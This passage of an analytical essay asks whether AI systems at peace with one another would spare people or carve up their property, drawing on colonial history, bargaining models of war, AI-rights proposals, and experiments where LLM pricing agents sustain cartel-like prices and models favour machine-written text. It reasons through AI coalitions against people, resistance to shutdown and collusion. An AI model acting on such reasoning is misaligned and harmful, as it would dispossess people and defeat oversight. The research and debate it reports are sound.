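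He illustrates this with a member of a pre-industrial tribe who tries to play two colonizing nations against each other by offering to help one trap the other. The nations' envoys understand at a glance what he needs ten minutes to explain. They also meet many times between his visits to haggle over trade and territory, and in those talks the nation he approached can hint at his offer. As the other nation grows suspicious, the trap loses its value. Finally, the other nation makes a better offer than the tribe could, and the two nations cheat him together.

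Ruthenis names no historical cases, but Britain's abandonment of the sultan of Zanzibar and, at Ghent, of the Indian nations fits his story. Both times, the weaker party's future was one item in a larger negotiation that it could not see.

Frequent talk does not guarantee agreement, however. European governments exchanged telegrams constantly in July 1914 and still went to war. *The case for AI property rights*, an essay Guive Assadi last edited in January 2026, argues that even rational parties can fail to agree because they may be unable to reveal their strength without losing an advantage, and because they cannot bind themselves to keep a bargain later. Assadi, who works for Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, expects AI systems to coordinate better than people do, but not perfectly. Neural networks are hard to interpret, even for the systems that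 run on them, and if two systems built a third to enforce their treaty, either could hide a back door in it.

A commenter on Ruthenis's post objects that colonizers mostly raced and fought one another, and that a people's fate depended partly on which side it chose. The commenter's example is that the Cherokees fared much better than the Pequot, which was true only until the United States had no serious rival in the region.

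### An illustration with three parties

An invented example helps show when the strong would leave the weak out. Two AI systems, A and B, each control 40 units of resources, and people, W, control 20. A and B can divide W's share equally, losing 4 units in total, or A can join W and fight B.

Dividing W's share leaves 16 units after costs, so A ends with 48. If A joins W, it gains B's 40 units if it wins and loses its own 40 if it doesn't. It pays for the war either way. With a 60 percent chance of winning and a war cost of 15, A expects to end with 40 + 24 − 16 − 15 = 33 units. With a 90 percent chance and a cost of 5, it expects 40 + 36 − 4 − 5 = 67.

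| A's choice | Chance of winning | A's cost of war | What A expects to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everyone alone | – | – | 40 |
| Divide W's share with B | – | – | 48 |
| Join W against B | 60% | 15 | 33 |
| Join W against B | 90% | 5 | 67 |

W is safer the more it raises an ally's chance of winning and lowers the ally's war cost. People who controlled power stations or chip factories might do both. At a war cost of 15, A would need about a 79 percent chance of winning before it preferred siding with W to a deal with B. W can also protect itself by making its share harder to take. If taking and dividing that share used up 20 units, A and B would have nothing left to divide. In 1896 Ethiopia made the losses from conquest too high for Italy, using rifles that Italy's rivals had helped Ethiopia obtain.

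But W may lose everything even when A expects 67 from fighting beside it, because B can make a counter-offer. Suppose the war would also cost B 5 units. With a 10 percent chance of winning, B expects only 3 from fighting. If A and B divide W's share instead, they have 96 units between them. They could agree on 70 for A and 26 for B, which leaves both better off than a war would.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, uses the bargaining model of war from political science to explain why such a deal usually exists. War destroys things, so two parties who agree on their chances can find a division that both prefer to fighting. If each has an even chance and war would destroy a fifth of the total, each expects two-fifths from fighting, which leaves a fifth to bargain over. The deal fails if they disagree about who would win or do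 not trust each other to keep it. Goldstein is writing about people and AI systems, but the model applies equally to two AI systems. In the illustration, B would have to give up 14 units and then live beside a much stronger A, which might come back for more. If B refuses for that reason, W is saved because A and B mistrust each other, which is the reverse of what Hanson hoped for.

Winning the war would not make W safe either. A would then hold 75 units and could take W's 20 on its own. W needs A to have a lasting reason to leave it alone. That reason need not be overwhelming, because A gains only 8 units from the original deal with B. A would give up those 8 units if it cared enough about W, if trade with W were worth more, or if breaking the rules endangered A's own property.

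### AI systems that side with people

Another commenter on Ruthenis's post argues that AI systems with random selfish goals have little in common, but systems that are partly aligned with people can easily unite around their shared concern for people. The misaligned systems might then form an opposing coalition, as Germany and Japan did against the Allies in the Second World War. Ruthenis conceded that the argument he had attacked was not the strongest of its kind.

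The example of the Allies also shows that such a coalition may offer little protection. The Allies included Britain, which was ruling India at the time, and Stalin's Soviet Union. They could fight a common enemy without sharing much concern for weaker peoples.

*Against Coercion* (November 2026) offers an argument that depends less on concern for people. It proposes a social contract under which AI systems would own their weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and the computing resources they need to exist. The contract would protect AI systems from one another as well as from people, so all of them would have a reason to help people stop any system that tried to seize control. This is plausible for a takeover by a single system, but much less so for an agreement among all the systems to divide what people own, because no system would lose its place. European states united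 against Napoleon when he threatened to dominate them, but that did not protect Africans from European rule seventy years later.

People therefore need some AI systems that value them for their own sake. Yudkowsky told D'Angelo that building even one such system is the alignment problem, so the coalition reply depends on partial success at alignment, even though it is meant to work if alignment fails. Partial success might still be easier than full success, and one strong ally could make it much harder for the other systems to rob people.

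*Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests a more practical option, personal AI agents that find deals for their owners and negotiate the terms. These could answer Ruthenis, since people would then have representatives who could bargain as often and as precisely as any other AI system. The difficulty is ensuring that the agents are loyal to their owners. Loyalty was also a problem with the regents on Java, who profited from the crops they made villagers deliver.

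### Whether trade pays better than war

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) starts from present law, under which an AI system is the property of the company that made it. If a system's goals overlap with the company's by 40 percent, the company gains by switching it off and replacing it with one whose goals overlap by 80 percent. The first system would then achieve none of its goals, so it has a reason to resist, and the company has a reason to act first.

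In the model, if one side attacks while the other holds back, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Together they would have 6,000 if they left each other alone, but each does better by attacking, whatever the other does. A contract not to attack would not help, because the victim of a breach would no longer be around to sue.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for harm. An AI system might, for example, give people a cancer treatment in exchange for computing time. In the model, each trade gives both sides a payoff of 3. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than 5,000, which is more than it would get from a successful surprise attack. In *44*, another episode of the podcast, Salib told Filan (2025) that the two sides can go to war only once but can trade every day.

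The model leaves out discounting, the practice of valuing later gains less than present ones. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just require more trades, but that is true only if the discount is very small. At 5 percent a year, trade would have to bring each side about 250 a year, a twentieth of the prize for a successful attack, to ever match that prize. Their final version of the game also doesn't guarantee peace. If either side expects an attack, its best response is still to attack, so Salib and Goldstein want to grant the rights early, as a sign of good faith.

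They also answer people who expect human work to become worthless. Suppose a lawyer earns 1,000 dollars an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She saves money by hiring an accountant who takes an hour and charges 300 dollars, because half an hour of her time is worth 500 dollars. Similarly, an AI system devoted to finding prime numbers might pay people to look after its servers, even if it could do that work better itself.

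Salib and Goldstein admit that this can fail. An AI system can copy itself, so it may never run short of time the way the lawyer does. If it is short of energy instead, and people need the same energy to live, keeping them alive may take more energy than their work is worth. If a system could defeat people while losing almost nothing, they write, "We are dead either way." For less powerful systems, they suggest legal limits on self-improvement, and perhaps a device that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI systems attacked. In terms of the illustration, the device would make whoever divided W's share lose more by doing so.

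They cite evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict, and in an experiment, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these studies had roughly equal abilities, and neither side could do without the other's goodwill for long.

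Colonial history is less encouraging. The Dutch East India Company wanted Bandanese nutmeg every year, but it did not need the Bandanese, because slaves could grow it instead. Salib and Goldstein's model also leaves out the company's first approach, which was to try to make the islanders trade on its terms. They recognize that if people could destroy AI systems freely, people's offers to them would resemble threats more than bargains. Once AI systems were stronger, people would face the same danger from them. The model also has only one AI player. If several AI systems agreed not to bid against one another, people would face a single buyer, as Indian nations did when they sold land under Marshall's rule.

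### The cost of breaking a shared law

In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, a reply to his first critics, Hanson argued that robots would have the same reasons for restraint as people do if they gained power gradually while living and trading among us. Short people could kill all the tall people tonight if they could organize it, he wrote, but they know that blond people might be next week's victims, and some of their best friends are tall. Most people could likewise agree to rob the retired, but they do not. He conceded that violence is more common between groups separated by geography or culture. Most colonizers and colonized peoples were separated by both, so the colonial cases do not meet the conditions under which he expects law to work.

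Katja Grace, an AI researcher who at first found Hanson's claim unlikely, asked whether the restraint depends on human sympathy. She found two reasons for restraint that would apply to any group of agents. Conspirators against a minority need to recruit a majority, and everyone they approach has a reason to report them. A successful theft also makes the next one easier to organize, so many who could join the first have reason to fear the second. She argued that both reasons weaken if an obvious line divides the victims from everyone else, because the thieves can then expect others to join them and can treat the theft as a special case. She therefore thought it would be terrible to give people and robots separate laws. Keene's dual order was a separation of this kind, though she does not mention it.

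Assadi has developed the argument furthest. He says the other 49 American states do not seize Alaska's property, worth about a trillion dollars, because a seizure on that scale would undermine trust in property everywhere. He cites Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalized industry without compensation and, as he told Filan, industrial output fell by 80 percent. The country was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation can explain only part of the collapse.

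In the interview, Filan objected that Alaskans resemble other Americans and still produce things. Filan added that AI systems could rob only those who did no useful work, so those who did useful work would have nothing to fear. Assadi replied that every AI system may become obsolete when better ones arrive, so even useful systems would not want a rule under which the useless may lose everything. This reply works only if AI systems expect progress to continue and doubt that they can upgrade themselves to keep up. It does not require people to have anything to sell, which is an advantage.

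The dispossession of the Cherokees is a hard case for this argument. Assadi calls it irrational because it taught other Indian nations not to trust the United States and made later wars worse. But Americans kept the land, and the white Georgians who won Cherokee farms in the lottery do not seem to have feared that they would be next. The line between the races was clear enough that white owners stayed confident in their own property after the Cherokees lost theirs. If Césaire was right that Hitler applied colonial methods to Europeans, the precedent did eventually spread, but a century later, too late for fear of it to have restrained anyone in Georgia.

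Assadi himself names Tasmania as the most plausible case in which taking everything was in the conquerors' interest. The Tasmanians had been isolated for about 12,000 years, and he says they had no authorities the British could negotiate with. He concludes that people are in most danger if they suddenly meet a separate, very powerful society of AI systems, and in less danger if many kinds of AI gradually join mixed organizations. He puts the chance of a sudden jump, driven by AI systems improving their own software, at 5 to 10 percent. If that estimate is too low, his argument that people would be protected holds much less often than he thinks.

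### Where the colonial comparison fails

People can design AI systems and decide, at least at first, how much they remember and whom they can talk to. No colonized people had such control over its future rulers. One commenter on Ruthenis's post proposes running AI as a service that handles a single request and then loses all memory of it, so that it would not know who had asked or whether anyone was watching. Goldstein suggests building AI systems with very different architectures to make it harder for them to coordinate. He compares them to a mob of twenty, which cannot overpower one man with six bullets unless it can coordinate. He would also tie AI systems to particular countries, so that they identify with existing states more than with one another.

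These choices have drawbacks. A system without memory cannot manage a long project, so companies have a commercial reason to build systems with memory. Owning AI systems gives people control, but it could also give the systems a common grievance. Assadi points to slave revolts, including the one in Haiti, whose first ruler ordered the killing of the French there in 1804. Like Salib and Goldstein, he proposes giving AI systems rights, but people would then give up some of the control that makes the colonial comparison misleading.

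People also differ in how much control they have over AI systems. A few companies own the most powerful ones, and a few governments can regulate them effectively. Britain's Parliament could reform the East India Company or end its rule, but the people of Bengal could do neither. By analogy, someone in a country with no influence over AI companies may be closer to the Bengalis' position than to Parliament's.

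The other large difference, which makes things worse, is that colonizers usually needed local people to grow crops, pay taxes and keep order, while AI systems might not. Assadi told Filan that the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles because this made Mexico easier to govern. He also said the Mongols planned to kill the inhabitants of the part of China they had conquered and turn it into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax the people instead. That argument works only if the people produce something worth taxing. AI systems that could run power stations and factories without human help would be more like the settlers who wanted the Cherokees' land and did not need their labor.

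People's control over AI systems and the systems' need for people are both likely to be greatest early on and to decline together. Goldstein explains that a peace made in this early period may not hold, because a side that expects its rival to grow stronger and demand better terms may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. Sudden jumps in ability are especially dangerous because they leave no time to adjust the bargain. He would limit how fast AI improves. He also warns that his model does not apply to systems vastly stronger than people, which would lose about as much in a conflict as a person loses by stepping on an anthill.

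### Losing some powers and keeping others

Much of this debate is about whether AI systems would kill people or take everything they own. Colonial rulers often did neither. Assadi sees this as a hopeful precedent for people, noting that some Indian royal houses kept their lands until 1948. But although those princes' property was fairly secure under British paramountcy, they no longer governed freely.

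None of these writers discusses divided sovereignty, but one can infer that peace among AI systems could leave people under a similar arrangement. D'Angelo suggested to Yudkowsky that AI systems would find it much easier to stop people from building rival systems than to exterminate humanity. People might then keep their homes, courts and elected governments while losing control over AI research, weapons and large energy projects. Some might be better off, as German peasants were when the emperor's courts could overrule their prince.

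AI systems that cared about people might divide power in this way too. Britain sincerely wanted to end the slave trade, and this was one reason Lagos lost control of its coast. A partly aligned system could protect people from other AI systems and also decide, for people's own good, which choices people were fit to make.

Hanson wants a law that both people and robots can accept, and Grace expects such a law to last as long as a majority, weighted by power, supports it. As AI systems grew stronger, people would make up less and less of that majority. They might then be unable to stop the majority from changing the law or reinterpreting its wording, as Britain did with its treaties in India.

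## Experiments on AI systems that cooperate at people's expense

The debate over whether peace among AI systems would protect people is mostly about future systems that could take what people own, but researchers can test smaller questions on existing models. Economists have examined whether AI sellers avoid undercutting one another, a practice that costs customers money. Other researchers have examined whether models favour one another's work over people's.

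### Sellers that avoid a price war

When two shops sell similar goods, each can usually gain by charging a little less than the other. Customers benefit as this competition lowers prices, but if both shops keep their prices high, they earn more and customers pay more. Competition law generally forbids shop owners to agree to do this, but the law is hard to apply when prices stay high without any agreement.

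Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether GPT-4, a leading model of the time, would hold back in this way. Two simulated firms each used a separate copy of GPT-4 to set prices, with instructions to maximize long-run profit. In each of 300 rounds, both copies set a price, then received the rival's price and their own sales and profit. They could leave notes for themselves but could not communicate with each other, and nobody told them that the rival was a computer program.

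Each product cost 1 to make. Out of every 100 possible customers, a seller charging p₁ against a rival charging p₂ got 100 × w₁ ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + 1), where w₁ = e^(4(2 − p₁)) and w₂ = e^(4(2 − p₂)). The remaining customers bought nothing. If both sellers charge 1.47, each earns about 22, and neither can earn more in that round by changing its price. If both charge 1.92, each earns about 34, the most they can make together, and the number of customers who buy nothing rises from 6 to 27. But if one seller then cut its price to 1.60, it would earn about 41 in that round and its rival would earn 17.

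Fish and her co-authors tried two sets of instructions, neither of which mentioned cooperation, with 21 runs of each. Both led to prices above the competitive level of 1.47. One set included a warning against actions that undermine profitability, and prices sometimes rose even above 1.92. The other included a reminder that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more, and prices averaged 1.69.

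The copies' notes help explain the high prices. Of the 239 sentences in them about price wars, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers reset the simulation to an early round and replaced a copy's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The copy then charged substantially more. The copies also tended to answer a rival's price cut with cuts of their own that faded over several rounds, much as members of a human cartel punish a cheat.

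A similar experiment with auctions is a closer parallel to Marshall's rule against competing bids for Indian land. When the instructions for two GPT-4 bidders included a reminder that lower bids bring higher profits, the bidders often bid well below what the item was worth to them, and their profit averaged 11.5 percent of that value. When the reminder was instead that higher bids win more often, they bid almost the full value and their profit averaged 0.6 percent of it.

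Fish and colleagues repeated the pricing experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a more capable model that was two years newer, using the instructions that had produced the higher prices. The average price was 1.79, so customers still paid well above the competitive level.

### Markets with different models

Real competitors may buy their pricing software from different companies. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, therefore put four sellers in a similar market and ran them on the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, with reasoning at the lowest setting. Lee ran each combination 20 times, for 200 rounds each time. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. Lee measured the sellers' gain as their profit above the competitive level divided by the extra profit a monopolist would make, so competition scores 0 percent and monopoly scores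 100 percent.

| Sellers | Average price | Share of the monopolist's extra profit |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

Customers paid most in the GPT markets, where the sellers earned less than they would have by competing. Prices drifted so high that many customers left. The sellers' notes contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near the other sellers' prices. High prices alone are therefore poor evidence of successful cooperation. Four of the 20 Gemini markets also stayed at 3.00, the price at which every Gemini seller opened, and each seller in those markets made less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, the sellers described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

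The evidence only partly supports Goldstein's suggestion that very different AI systems would find it harder to coordinate. The market with one model of each kind was significantly more competitive than the average single-model market. But across all the mixed markets, sellers captured 31 percent of the extra profit, compared with 40 percent in the single-model markets, and chance could explain that difference. Gemini and Claude captured more of the extra profit together than either did in a single-model market.

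*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that telling models not to collude, without explaining how to avoid it, brought prices down almost to cost. Lee describes a contrary result by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, who had pairs of models choose quantities instead of prices. In that experiment, a written prohibition did not reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did. The effect of an instruction may therefore depend on the market and the model, so a regulator could not safely rely on instructions.

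The way a firm sets up its model also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market in which the cheaper seller wins every customer. Models that saw the full price history and chose a new price every round could keep prices high. Models that saw only a summary, and every 25 rounds chose how often to charge each possible price, moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other.

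There is some evidence from real markets, though it involves older software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations, where profit margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software but not when only one did. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect a similar pattern with AI agents, because human sellers who follow simple rules can limit the agents' ability to sustain high prices.

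### A preference for machine-written text

The pricing experiments did not test whether a model treats other AI systems better than it treats people. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing this by asking models to choose between two descriptions of the same thing, one written by a person and one by a model. The descriptions covered 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote descriptions and made the choices. Every pair appeared in both orders, because models often favour a text for its position.

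The models might have preferred machine-written advertisements because they were better. To check, the researchers showed texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to 13 human assistants, six for each kind of item, without revealing who had written what. If the machine-written text were better, people should prefer it too, so the researchers counted as bias only the amount by which models chose it more often than people did.

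| Share choosing the model's text | People, GPT-4 text | Models, GPT-4 text | People, GPT-3.5 text | Models, GPT-3.5 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstracts | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Film summaries | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The product results are the most convincing because both versions of each advertisement contained roughly the same information. GPT-4 had extracted the facts from the human advertisement, and the models wrote from that list. For the papers, the model worked from the full text and might have put something useful in its abstract that the human author had left out. The check also assumes that people notice every real advantage of a text, and six assistants are too few to show how people in general would choose.

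Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 of these choices to see whether each model favoured its own writing. The estimated advantage was 1.9 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. Yet models from different companies shared a taste for GPT-4's product descriptions, which every model chose between 77 and 95 percent of the time. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found a similar taste in models that judged summaries, including summaries by smaller models.

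This preference need not involve loyalty to AI systems, and telling a model who wrote a text can reverse it. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), models judging literary style chose the AI version 49.7 percent of the time when it had no label, 39.6 percent when it was correctly labelled as written by an AI, and 62.7 percent when it was falsely labelled as written by a human. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) likewise found that model judges scored texts lower when they were labelled with a model's name than with a person's.

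*LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found a different kind of favouritism. The models it tested gave extra weight to an answer that other AI systems agreed on, but did not discount an answer that people agreed on. The cause is unknown, partly because developers publish little about how they train models to treat other AI systems.

In Laurito's experiment, people who write without a model's help lose out, possibly to other people who use one. Laurito and colleagues compare the effect to a tax, because sellers and job applicants might have to pay for a good model to get fair consideration. They regard a separate economy of AI agents that deal mostly with one another as a more speculative danger.

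### Bargaining between models and people

Models do not consistently outperform people in negotiations. *PieArena* (2026) measured how people and models divided the surplus, meaning the value of a deal beyond what each side could get without it. In one simulated deal with a surplus of $200,000, people took 39.7 percent. In a hiring negotiation they took 53.8 percent, but the sample was too small to distinguish this from an even split.

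Other work finds that models concede easily in negotiation. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites earlier studies which found that persistent people could exploit models, and that models accepted trades where a person would hold out for more. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) describes a group bargaining experiment in which models made cautious offers that others usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often. Cautious models may be easy for people to deal with, but they could concede less if companies trained them to win.

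Training can also change whom a model trusts. *Social Priors* (2026) used a game in which one player sends money to another and hopes to get some back. After ten fair exchanges, models with antisocial training sent 7.30 dollars to an ordinary person but only 3.70 to someone who used an AI assistant. Models with prosocial training sent about 8.60 to each. The antisocial models sent less to the partner with the closer connection to AI, the opposite of what we would expect if they were siding with AI against people.

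People can exclude AI systems too. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people play a bargaining game in groups of three. Any two players could agree on how to divide 12 points and leave the third with nothing. The screen labelled some players as AI, although all were human. In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18 percent less per round.

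Exclusion accounted for less than a third of that gap. Players labelled AI joined 83.5 percent of final agreements, compared with 88.2 percent for those labelled human, but they received less when they did join, even in agreements that all three players accepted. As with the unequal treaties, being party to an agreement did not guarantee fair terms.

Personal agents, which *Multipolar AI is Underrated* recommends, could bargain for people, but they might leave some people worse off than others. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents traded employees' belongings for a week. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that sellers with the stronger of two models earned $2.68 more per item, and buyers with it paid $2.45 less. The average deal was worth a little over $20. People with the weaker model did not clearly notice their disadvantage.

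### The distance from colonial rule

Unlike European governments, the AI sellers had no recognized status in relation to one another. A GPT-4 copy that kept its price high had no information about whether its rival was a program or a shopkeeper, so it was avoiding undercutting a competitor rather than favoring a fellow AI. In a real market, the profit would go to the human-owned firm using the model.

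Customers facing high prices also keep powers that colonized peoples lost. They can refuse to buy, and voters can ask their government to ban a pricing program. The Bandanese could do neither, because the Dutch East India Company claimed the right to punish them for selling to anyone else. The bidders in Fish's auctions had no power to punish the seller for selling to others.

AI models' preference for machine-written text resembles the standard of civilization in that the test is unwritten and the judges favour what resembles their own work. But the models' test is easier to pass, since a person can do so by asking a model to rewrite an advertisement, whereas Japan needed about forty years to end foreign consular courts on its territory.

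None of these experiments gave two AI systems a chance to divide something that a person already held. Godazgar's game could come closer if two models and one person played it, with the person starting with most of the points. Researchers could then compare how often the models joined forces against the person with how often they joined forces against a third model in the same position. If the rates were equal, the person would be losing because they were the richest player, not because the models favoured each other over people.
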